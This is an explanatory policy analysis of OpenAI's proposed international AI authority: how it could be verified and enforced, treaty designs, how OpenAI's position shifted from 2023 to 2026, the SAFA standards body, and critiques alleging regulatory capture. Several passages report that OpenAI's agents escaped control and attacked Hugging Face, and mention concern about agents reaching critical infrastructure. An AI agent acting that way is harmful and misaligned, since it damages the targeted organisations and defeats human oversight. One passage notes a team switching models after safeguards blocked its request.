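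On balance, this weakness is a reason for doubt. The IAEA checks records that a state has already collected from its own nuclear plants, but inspectors sent to the United States now would have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for information that the US government has no general right to demand. The weakness could help an international authority in one respect, since neither country has a powerful national inspectorate that would resist a foreign one.

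### An answer to a breach

The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, which gives them a strong means of punishing a violator. In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If that forecast is right, close to two-fifths of China's advanced computing power would depend partly on how hard the United States enforces its rules.

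China can retaliate. It supplies gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended a pause on its export restrictions but reserved the right to act later. It can also restrict rare earths, though the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, thought this would destroy the two countries' trade truce. Each government can therefore hurt the other, which might deter cheating, but each might also ignore a minor or ambiguous breach to avoid a trade war.

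The United States has also used chip controls so freely that they may stop working as a penalty. Sanctions can enforce an agreement only if countries expect to avoid them by complying. China's commerce ministry said the November restrictions violated what Trump and Xi had agreed, so in its view China was punished without having broken the agreement.

It is even harder to see who would punish the United States for a breach. The United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council. If either broke the agreement, the only credible response may be for the other to resume the race, and that threat would deter only a government that prefers restraint.

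An honest mistake could also look like a breach. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, asked what would happen if escaped agents like OpenAI's reached sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how one government could assure the other that it was not attacking. This makes the incident channel useful even without any power to punish. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis occurs.

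The IAEA's Board took three and a half years to refer Iran to the Security Council, whereas a hidden data centre could finish a large training run within a year. An AI agreement would therefore need penalties that followed automatically from the inspectors' findings, which the major powers have never accepted for nuclear weapons.

### What the midterm elections changed

The US elections of November 2026 gave control of Congress to politicians more likely to regulate AI. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Trump's party. He cites surveys in which four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down.

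An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which Democrats could reach with four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, so if every Democrat votes in favour, 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans must join them. Wiblin doubts that strong rules could get that much support at the present level of concern.

Wiblin suggests Congress could also fund CAISSI through the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto, and question company staff under oath about incidents and unpublished safety tests. These measures would help the United States learn what its developers are doing, which would make it a more useful partner in an international agreement.

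The president negotiates treaties, and 67 senators must approve one if all 100 vote. Congress could pass a resolution supporting the authority OpenAI proposes and offer to fund it, but could not make Trump, who will be in office until January 2029, sign a treaty to create it.

The Republican defeat may even have complicated relations with China. The Straits Times connects the new chip restrictions to the momentum that American China hawks gained after it. Wiblin sees stricter export controls as an advantage because they would strengthen the American position if a president ever sought an AI treaty. But they would help only if the president was prepared to relax them in exchange, and many politicians who support the controls want them to be permanent.

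### The argument from time

Even willing governments might be too slow. Three years after Guterres endorsed the idea, the UN had a scientific panel and a discussion forum, the Global Dialogue, which next meets in May 2027. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, warned that meaningful human control would become harder to exert in the coming years. It asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but no such agreement is in sight. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If that happened, the technology could change greatly between a treaty's first draft and its ratification.

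The case against this pessimism is that governments can move quickly when frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the United States and China had announced an incident channel by the end of September. Wiblin expects another shock at least as large could make governments 10 or 100 times more willing to act. He therefore wants people to draft good laws in advance, since politicians will have little time to think after such a shock.

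This advice is sensible, but it is a weak basis for a plan meant to prevent the first serious accident. Waiting for a shock works only if the shock is bad enough to persuade Trump and Xi but mild enough that they can still respond. The agreements governments reached quickly in 1963 were also modest. Neither the hotline nor the test ban required either country to admit inspectors, and the Soviet refusal to allow more than a few inspections was a main reason the ban left out underground tests.

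A small agreement covering incident reports and perhaps common tests therefore looks possible within a year or two. An authority with inspectors and power over releases would take much longer, and would come too late if the shorter forecasts for superintelligence are right.

### Three designs, by who must consent

How hard it would be to reach agreement depends partly on how many governments must agree. OpenAI's post does not specify a number, and later proposals differ widely on it.

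| Design | Who has to agree | Main reason to join | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal UN agency | As many states as possible, including the United States and China | A say over systems that other countries build | The two most important members can stay out |
| Club led by the United States | The United States and the few allies that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them | Access to chips, AI models and export markets | China may build a rival club |
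| US-China agreement first | The United States and China | Assurance that the main rival is also holding back | All other states must live with terms set by two |

A universal agency would have the most legitimacy. Countries without large AI developers use foreign AI in government services and infrastructure but have no say in how companies build or release it. A majority of the General Assembly could begin negotiations over American objections, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. An agency without the United States and China would have very few frontier projects to inspect. Regroup Playbook suggests making the task easier by copying the 1944 aviation conference in Chicago. American and British delegates could not agree on routes and fares, so they left those to bilateral deals and settled the technical rules on safety. An AI agency could leave export controls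 and access to chips to smaller groups. That might work for incident reports and test methods, but a limit on how fast a country's developers may advance is a commercial matter as well as a safety rule.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) described how such a club could work. As in the aviation model, an international organisation would certify countries, and national regulators would oversee individual companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell chips to those countries, much as Ho and colleagues proposed. Companies that wanted to keep their export markets would then press their governments to join.

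The scheme builds a penalty into membership, so no vote is needed after each breach. It does not need China's consent at the start. But the United States could hardly pass the scheme's test today, because federal law does not require incidents to be reported. Other countries may also dislike depending on American goodwill. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that his team had tried to use closed American models against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model. A country that can get good models from China has less to lose by staying out of an American club. Like the aviation convention, the scheme leaves out military projects.

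The third design, a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has the fewest parties but the most difficult ones. It would start with a coalition led by the United States and China and let others join. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in monitored facilities. These limits would stop work at the frontier, whereas OpenAI's plan would let large projects continue under supervision. MIRI acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

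In November 2026 the two governments were discussing how to define an incident, so they were far from agreeing to MIRI's treaty. Still, this design is the only one of the three whose necessary parties are already in talks. If they exchange incident reports and compare test methods, they could later extend the arrangement to inspections of a few declared data centres, and the states behind the September statement could join then. The US government can share only the incidents it knows about, so the earliest useful step is probably a US law that makes developers report serious incidents to it.

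## What OpenAI did with the proposal afterwards

A common claim is that OpenAI floated an international authority in 2023 and then dropped the idea. To check it, one has to decide what pursuing such an idea would look like. Four kinds of action would count:

1. Repeating in public that the world needs such a body.
2. Publishing a design that settles questions the 2023 post left open, such as who belongs to the body and what it can do.
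3. Formally asking governments to create it.
4. Adopting elements of it voluntarily, which the post described as the first stage.

A company risks almost nothing by giving a speech, but a detailed design or a formal request could subject it to inspections. Voluntary adoption is harder to interpret, because a developer that tests its models before release may be preparing for an authority, protecting its reputation, or trying to show that an authority is unnecessary.

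### 2023 and 2024: the idea becomes one option among several

Altman repeated the idea for about a year. During a world tour in May and June 2023, he again cited the IAEA as a model in Abu Dhabi, and a few days later he told a Beijing conference by video that the world needed Chinese researchers' help with AI safety. He added little to the proposal's design at either event.

OpenAI took the first voluntary steps that July, when it and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have inside and outside experts test models before release, protect unreleased weights against theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. Nobody had the power to punish a company that broke these promises. They overlap with the audits, safety tests and security levels in the post. As in the post, weaker models were exempt, since the promises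 about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the best then available.

Days later OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to share safety research and good practice. The Forum was a modest version of the coordination among leading developers that OpenAI had called for in its post, and it could not inspect its members or block the release of a model.

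OpenAI also acted on the third part of its plan, safety research. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, outlasted the team and set OpenAI's own capability thresholds.

OpenAI did not publish a design for the authority in these years. Brundage helped write the 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues on international institutions, but the paper did not represent OpenAI's position.

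In February 2024 Altman told the World Governments Summit in Dubai, by video link, that he still wanted a body like the IAEA and that companies such as his should not write the rules. In a podcast that May he described a narrower job for it, making sure that the most powerful systems went through reasonable safety testing, and said he worried about regulators going too far.

In a Washington Post article in July 2024, Altman recalled his earlier support for something like the IAEA but now called it only one possible model. Another was a network of national AI safety institutes, with a fund to expand computing power in countries that followed democratic rules for AI. A third was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Neither alternative involves inspectors or the power to stop the release of an AI system. Altman mainly argued for an American-led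 coalition to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, although he also wanted continuing talks with China.

### 2025: competition takes over

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. The company described the United States as competing with a Chinese Communist Party determined to lead the world by 2030, and it used R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to judge how close the contest was. Its main requests, none of which requires an international authority, concerned federal rules that would override state laws, export policy, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

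When Altman returned to the Senate in May, he asked for regulation that would not slow his company down, and said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and six days after that he had put his name to a plan for an authority that could restrict deployment. This is the clearest reversal in the record, and the power to restrict deployment is the one that would have mattered most to OpenAI's business.

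The company's longer-term thinking changed less. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025) distinguishes two views of AI. If AI is a "normal technology", ordinary policy will be enough, and most developers and open-source models should face little new regulation. If superintelligence arrives at a speed society has never dealt with, typical regulation may not achieve much. In that case, OpenAI expected to work closely with the US executive branch and related agencies in several countries, such as the safety institutes, on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

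This keeps the outline of the 2023 post, with light rules for present systems and international measures for superintelligence, but replaces the proposed authority with cooperation between existing agencies. OpenAI did not explain how these agencies would stop a developer that refused to cooperate. It also wrote that safety research could inform a global decision on whether to slow down the whole field, but did not say who would make that decision.

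None of OpenAI's main appeals to the US government in 2025 centered on an international body. The November recommendations, where one would have fitted most naturally, do not include it. Altman may well have mentioned the IAEA in interviews during these months.

### 2026: four calls for an international body

Altman revived the idea on 19 February 2026, when he told the AI summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. He wanted it to be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances, a requirement that was not in the 2023 post.

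Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was more specific on 13 May, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing. He said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He thought AI went beyond the usual issues of trade. The post had left open who would lead such a body and who would belong to it. Lehane's version departs from the nuclear model, because no country leads the IAEA. China would also have little reason to join a safety body that its main rival runs.

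OpenAI's detailed work was on American institutions, and it has published nothing comparable for an international authority. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, released on 3 June 2026, proposes a federal framework based on existing state laws, a stronger CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre), and a government-wide plan for AI-related emergencies.

The most direct statement since 2023 came five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, including by slowing frontier development when safety and society need time to catch up.

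In the 2023 post, developers would have coordinated any slowdown among themselves, and an international organisation would only have backed the agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI made slowing development one of the organisation's purposes. But it dropped inspection, audits and the threshold, and an organisation that "helps coordinate" has a weaker role than one that supervises every project above a certain level. To slow development, the organisation would still need to know who was complying, which would require some kind of inspection.

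The timing is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, because "ultimately" is no more urgent than the "eventually" of three years earlier. Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and thought that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. If so, the world would need a way to slow AI development at about that time.

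Altman published his next version in the Financial Times on 1 July, after a G7 summit in France where the heads of the leading developers discussed common standards with governments. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that would set accepted standards and give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. It could also act as a governance mechanism over the companies and protect against commercial pressure to race. He modelled it on international rules for aviation and finance and on the IAEA.

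This version fixed a weakness in the 2023 plan by giving countries and companies a reason to join. The forum would make AI available to those that took part and followed the rules, much as the promise of civilian nuclear technology gave countries a reason to join the IAEA. But neither OpenAI nor the forum could guarantee that access. Less than three weeks before the article appeared, the US Commerce Department had cut off all foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. A country that accepted the forum's rules would need some assurance that Washington would not cut off its access too.

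SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question and reported that Brookings Institution analysts wanted the G7 to accept the industry's offer of help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Altman's description of the forum includes standards, experts and a reward for good behaviour, but not inspectors.

Two weeks later, Lehane described how the international framework might come about. States would pass similar laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the United States would use that standard as the basis for a global one. OpenAI calls the first half of this route "reverse federalism". The route is more concrete than the 2023 sequence, which went from companies to countries to an agency, because some of the state laws already exist. But it makes the international step depend on Congress, and other countries would join a system whose main rules American legislators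 had already written.

Lehane also wanted the framework to rest on democratic values and support "good guys" against misuse, though in May he had wanted China in the global body. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* says the company has also called for closer cooperation among safety institutes so that "democracies and like-minded nations" can share evaluations. OpenAI has not explained how one institution could be a club of democracies and also include China or, if it has two institutions in mind, how they would divide the work.

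### September 2026: standards in place of an authority

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made OpenAI more willing to accept binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. He endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had declined to support until the recent jump in capabilities. He also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to measuring capability, preserving human control, and deciding when development should slow or stop.

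The requirements would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories, so the 2023 exemption remained. Lehane wrote that the requirements should not burden start-ups or researchers far from the frontier, or become a policy against open-weight models.

OpenAI set out the international part on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes its main request, that the United States "should lead an effort" with other countries to develop global technical standards for frontier AI, and recursive self-improvement in particular. OpenAI argued that national rules were starting to diverge, that countries acting alone could not deal with the risks, and that expertise was unevenly spread.

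Some of the content is useful and fairly precise. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists what safety institutes would develop together: common ways to measure capability and progress towards self-improvement, rules for human oversight of automated research, and shared severity levels and thresholds for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) adds that some of the oversight rules would trigger an immediate review. It also names ten countries whose institutes could take part, including Japan, Britain, India and Kenya but not China.

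This plan differs most from the 2023 proposal in the powers it would give an international body. Each government would decide whether and how to write the standards into its own law. OpenAI said the standards were not meant to be a system of licensing, mandatory review before release, or approval of models. NDTV Profit reported, a little more loosely, that they would not "automatically" create such requirements, which leaves a government free to add them. Either way, no international body could require an audit or restrict a release, both of which OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have allowed.

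On the same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched their call for mandatory testing before release and a possible UN body to verify compliance. OpenAI had been well ahead of governments on this subject in 2023, but by that Monday in September 2026, more than 20 governments were asking for stronger controls than the company was.

Altman addressed the UN Security Council two days later. The Council was a very suitable place to ask for an international authority, since the IAEA reports its most serious cases there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he called for common standards for testing, risk assessment and human oversight, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels between governments and technical experts. The standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Altman said that no level of catastrophic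 risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

That last principle is stricter than anything in the 2023 post, which listed no control over training. But Altman left it to companies to follow, and Stanciuc's account of his proposals mentions no body that would check whether they did. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

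### Three paths, and no decision

In mid-October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry might handle the most advanced AI. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported this on 19 October, and 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* gives one of the fullest accounts.

The first path was an international organisation like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards. The second, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis, would merge the main developers or pool their output in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory shared by many countries. This institution would supply new models to the countries that took part. In the third, the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power and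 "melt" their chips. Altman called that outcome terrible and said he included it only for completeness.

The May 2023 post already included the first two paths, as the authority and the joint government project. The Information's sources said Altman leaned towards the authority. He told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within the next year which path to push for, so the company had not settled on its proposal nearly three and a half years after publishing it.

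Accounts differ on how strong this authority would be. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) describes a body that would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the use of computing power worldwide. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* also mentions audits before release. If Altman said this, he was privately leaning towards a plan much closer to the 2023 one than to what OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. But these are second-hand summaries of a report about a private meeting, and the outlets may have filled in details from the 2023 post.

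Altman also said that neither cooperative path would be easy, because both needed companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and OpenAI could not let its competitors gain an advantage in the meantime. According to the Russian edition of Inc., he also complained of a lack of workable proposals for limiting the speed of development. The complaint is fair, but OpenAI itself had suggested a yearly limit in 2023 and never worked out the details.

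### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While it called for international standards, OpenAI was also planning a private standards body with Anthropic and Google, two of its largest competitors. OpenAI said on 15 September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

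Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal system, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, relays The Information's account of what happened to that idea. The White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

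SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and work out how developers should keep promises they have already made. 龙 reports that it would also back the evaluators stationed inside the companies. SAFA would accredit independent auditors too, which could be valuable because there are still no agreed qualifications for auditing a frontier model.

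The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has real power because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels generally has to leave the business. SAFA would at first have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and a developer that disliked its findings could presumably resign. It would resemble FINRA only if Congress later made membership compulsory.

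In the autumn, the three companies still disagreed about whether SAFA should run safety tests itself or leave them to others. Its membership rules were also undecided, and its work might overlap with CAISI's. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but SAFA could include them later because it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessing. A body founded by three competitors would therefore control the threshold, which the 2023 post had not specified.

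Independence could also be a problem. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder and chief executive of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. METR already assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might end up working under rules that Barnes had helped to write for those companies. The candidates for other posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached.

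SAFA is closer to the audit function of the 2023 authority than to the merger in Altman's second path, though it would operate at national scale and have no power over releases. Infobae calls it a reduced version of that merger, but this seems wrong because the three companies would keep competing. SAFA also fits the first stage of the route OpenAI described in 2023, in which companies would adopt parts of what an agency might later require. On that reading, the first stage was still being set up in its fourth year. Lehane rightly wrote that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. But someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry, and that it may not solve the problem.

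The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On 24 October, Infobae still described the launch as a plan. Whether the companies have launched it since is unconfirmed.

### Why OpenAI went quiet

OpenAI has never explained why it said so little about the authority between July 2024 and February 2026. Four plausible reasons account for different parts of the record.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government rejected global governance of AI. OpenAI needed that government's help with power, chips and export rules, so it had good reason not to press for an international regulator. This probably explains the tone of the March submission, but not the July 2024 article, which downgraded the IAEA to one option while Biden was still president. It also doesn't explain why the idea returned in 2026, when Trump was as hostile to global rules as before. Politics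 seems to have influenced the form of the proposal more than whether OpenAI made it. Most of OpenAI's public versions from May 2026 onward gave the United States the leading role, which the 2023 post did not, although the June plan by Altman and Pachocki named no leader.

Competition is a better explanation for what OpenAI left out. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, and OpenAI cited it to the White House two months later. An authority with power over releases could hold back OpenAI while a Chinese developer continued, or delay a product while Google and Anthropic were catching up. By October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman told staff that the company could not give ground. But competition was at least as fierce in 2026 as in 2025, so it cannot explain why OpenAI started talking about an international body again.

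OpenAI more likely returned to the idea because AI was becoming more capable. Lehane said that growing capabilities had changed the company's mind about state bills. The attack on Hugging Face in September presumably added pressure, but all four calls for an international body came before it, so it cannot have started the change.

Many of the people behind the post also left OpenAI. Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Of the six people thanked in the post, Helen Toner left the board in November 2023 after the failed attempt to remove Altman, Jade Leung moved to the British government's AI safety institute, and John Schulman and Miles Brundage left in 2024. These departures may help explain why OpenAI never produced a design. Leung and Brundage were among the staff who knew most about international governance, and Brundage's work on verification with Baker and colleagues appeared only after he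 had left. The departures can't explain Altman's silence, since he was the idea's main public advocate and remained in charge.

The most charitable explanation for why OpenAI has not mentioned the authority every year is that it still supports the idea but considers it a measure for later. The original proposal said the world would "eventually" need the authority. The November 2025 recommendations support this reading, because they treat existing AI as ordinary technology and reserve exceptional measures for superintelligence.

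Treaties and chip-level controls both take years, so work on an authority that will be needed later has to start now. If OpenAI had taken both its ten-year forecast and the authority seriously, it would have worked out the authority's membership and powers in 2024 and 2025, even if no government was ready to listen.

### Which tests OpenAI met

| Period | Repeated the idea in public | Published a design | Formally asked governments for it | Adopted elements voluntarily |
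|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to December 2024 | Yes, though by July 2024 only as one option | No | No | Partly: outside testing, security promises and its own capability thresholds |
| 2025 | Not in its main policy appeals | No | No | Partly: it revised its thresholds and kept control of them |
| 2026 | Yes, four times between February and July | Only in outline, and for standards, not an authority | For standards and US law, not an authority | More than before: outside assessors and safety cases for training runs |

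The entry for formal requests in 2026 is debatable. Altman's article in the Financial Times was effectively addressed to governments, and Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body, but neither gave officials a proposal they could adopt. Anthropic did so in the United States. 龙 reports that it sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require developers to undergo at least two independent assessments a year. OpenAI has not put forward an international equivalent.

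OpenAI has acted on the proposal mostly by adopting measures voluntarily. It now admits outside assessors and writes safety cases before major training runs, and it has limited the release of a model because of its hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it also takes part in Appia, a project to make developers' safety practices compatible across companies and countries. An authority might require similar measures, but OpenAI can change or end these by itself, and its treatment of staff raises doubts about how much outside scrutiny it wants. 龙 reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for improperly sharing information with outside organisations, and that some of their colleagues privately questioned its commitment to safety afterwards.

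OpenAI's leaders have continued to support the idea of an international body. They called for one four times in the first seven months of 2026, and Altman reportedly still preferred it in October. But the company's published proposals no longer include the measures that would bind OpenAI: foreign inspectors, compulsory international audits and an outside authority with the power to restrict a release.

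## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics questioned OpenAI's motives within weeks of its 2023 proposal, before it published plans in 2026 that omitted the measures that would have bound it most tightly. They usually call their concern "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. The term covers three separate accusations: that OpenAI wanted rules to keep rivals out, that it wanted to write the rules that would bind it, and that it talked about distant dangers to avoid rules on present ones. Evidence for one accusation can count against another. For example, a company that lobbies for weaker rules is not using strict ones to shut out competitors.

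### Stigler's theory and later definitions

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate the phrase "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it in the 1971 article.

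He listed four things an industry can want from the state: money, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Barriers are often worth more than money, because established firms would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

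Stigler also looked for an industry's influence in the rules themselves. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. He found that the limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, the distances at which trucks competed best, and looser where farmers owned many trucks. Damage to the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

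Later economists thought Stigler had gone too far. An article in ProMarket, the publication of a research centre named after him, lists overclaiming as the first of his paper's five main weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accepts that some regulation benefits the public but says it can still hurt small firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: large drug companies can afford the trials that the US Food and Drug Administration requires far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business.

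*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a weak law or the absence of a law can be a case of capture, but a good law that a company lobbied for is not. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, OpenAI's post and almost every letter a company sends to a legislator are attempts at capture.

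The narrower definition is more useful here. No government adopted the 2023 proposal, so no capture has occurred yet. The question is whether an authority built to OpenAI's outline would have served the company at the public's expense. The table lists the three arguments that it would.

| Charge | Premises | Conclusion about the 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping rivals out | Inspections and audits cost small firms proportionally more than large ones. The danger is too slight to justify this | The authority would mainly protect OpenAI from competition |
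| Writing the rules | Developers know more than regulators do. Companies would adopt measures first, and governments would copy them | The authority would enforce whatever suited OpenAI, whether strict or weak |
| Changing the subject | Lawmakers have little time for AI. Existing models already do harm, and the proposal exempts them | Work on the authority would delay rules on the products OpenAI sells |

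### Keeping rivals out

The best-known version of this charge appeared two weeks after OpenAI's post. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) divided supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", a pairing the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. In his account of Prohibition, devout Christians believed alcohol was ruining America, while criminals made fortunes selling it illegally. The Baptists of AI, he argued, honestly fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source projects. He thought the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

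Andreessen repeated the argument on a podcast that summer. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying that large companies want "a government-protected cartel" in which nobody can compete without "fleets of lawyers" and long compliance checklists. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to say which companies he meant.

His main evidence was the Dodd-Frank law. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he wrote that those banks had since become much larger. Dodd-Frank also shows the danger of exempting smaller firms. In 2018 Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the law's strictest requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023, although economists disagree about how much the change contributed.

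Two prominent AI scientists made similar accusations in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He said lobbyists used this fear to argue for harmful laws. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulation of the industry.

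Some of these accusers had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in start-ups, and *The Precautionary Empire*, published on its website, explains that the firm built a political programme to defend them. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, LeCun's employer, which was then releasing its strongest models for anyone to download. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and their examples include Andreessen and LeCun.

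The same caution applies to the opponents of a joint American regulator in 2026. Zuckerberg's company would have been subject to it, and Huang's sells chips to the developers it would have slowed. In September Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times. The charge of capture depends on this claim, because if the danger is imaginary, an expensive inspection system can do little except protect the firms that can afford it. The attack on Hugging Face that July made it harder to argue that loss of control was imaginary, though an attack on one company is far from the destruction of humanity.

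OpenAI's simplest defence is that its proposal would exempt start-ups and open-source projects until they approached the frontier. The cost of reaching the frontier already keeps most of them out. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

The exemption does not prove OpenAI's good faith, because small firms often get favourable terms even in regulation that an industry wants. Stigler found this in the American oil import quotas of 1959. The smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. He argued that small firms have more political influence than their market share would suggest. OpenAI might therefore have needed an exemption to get any support, whatever its motives.

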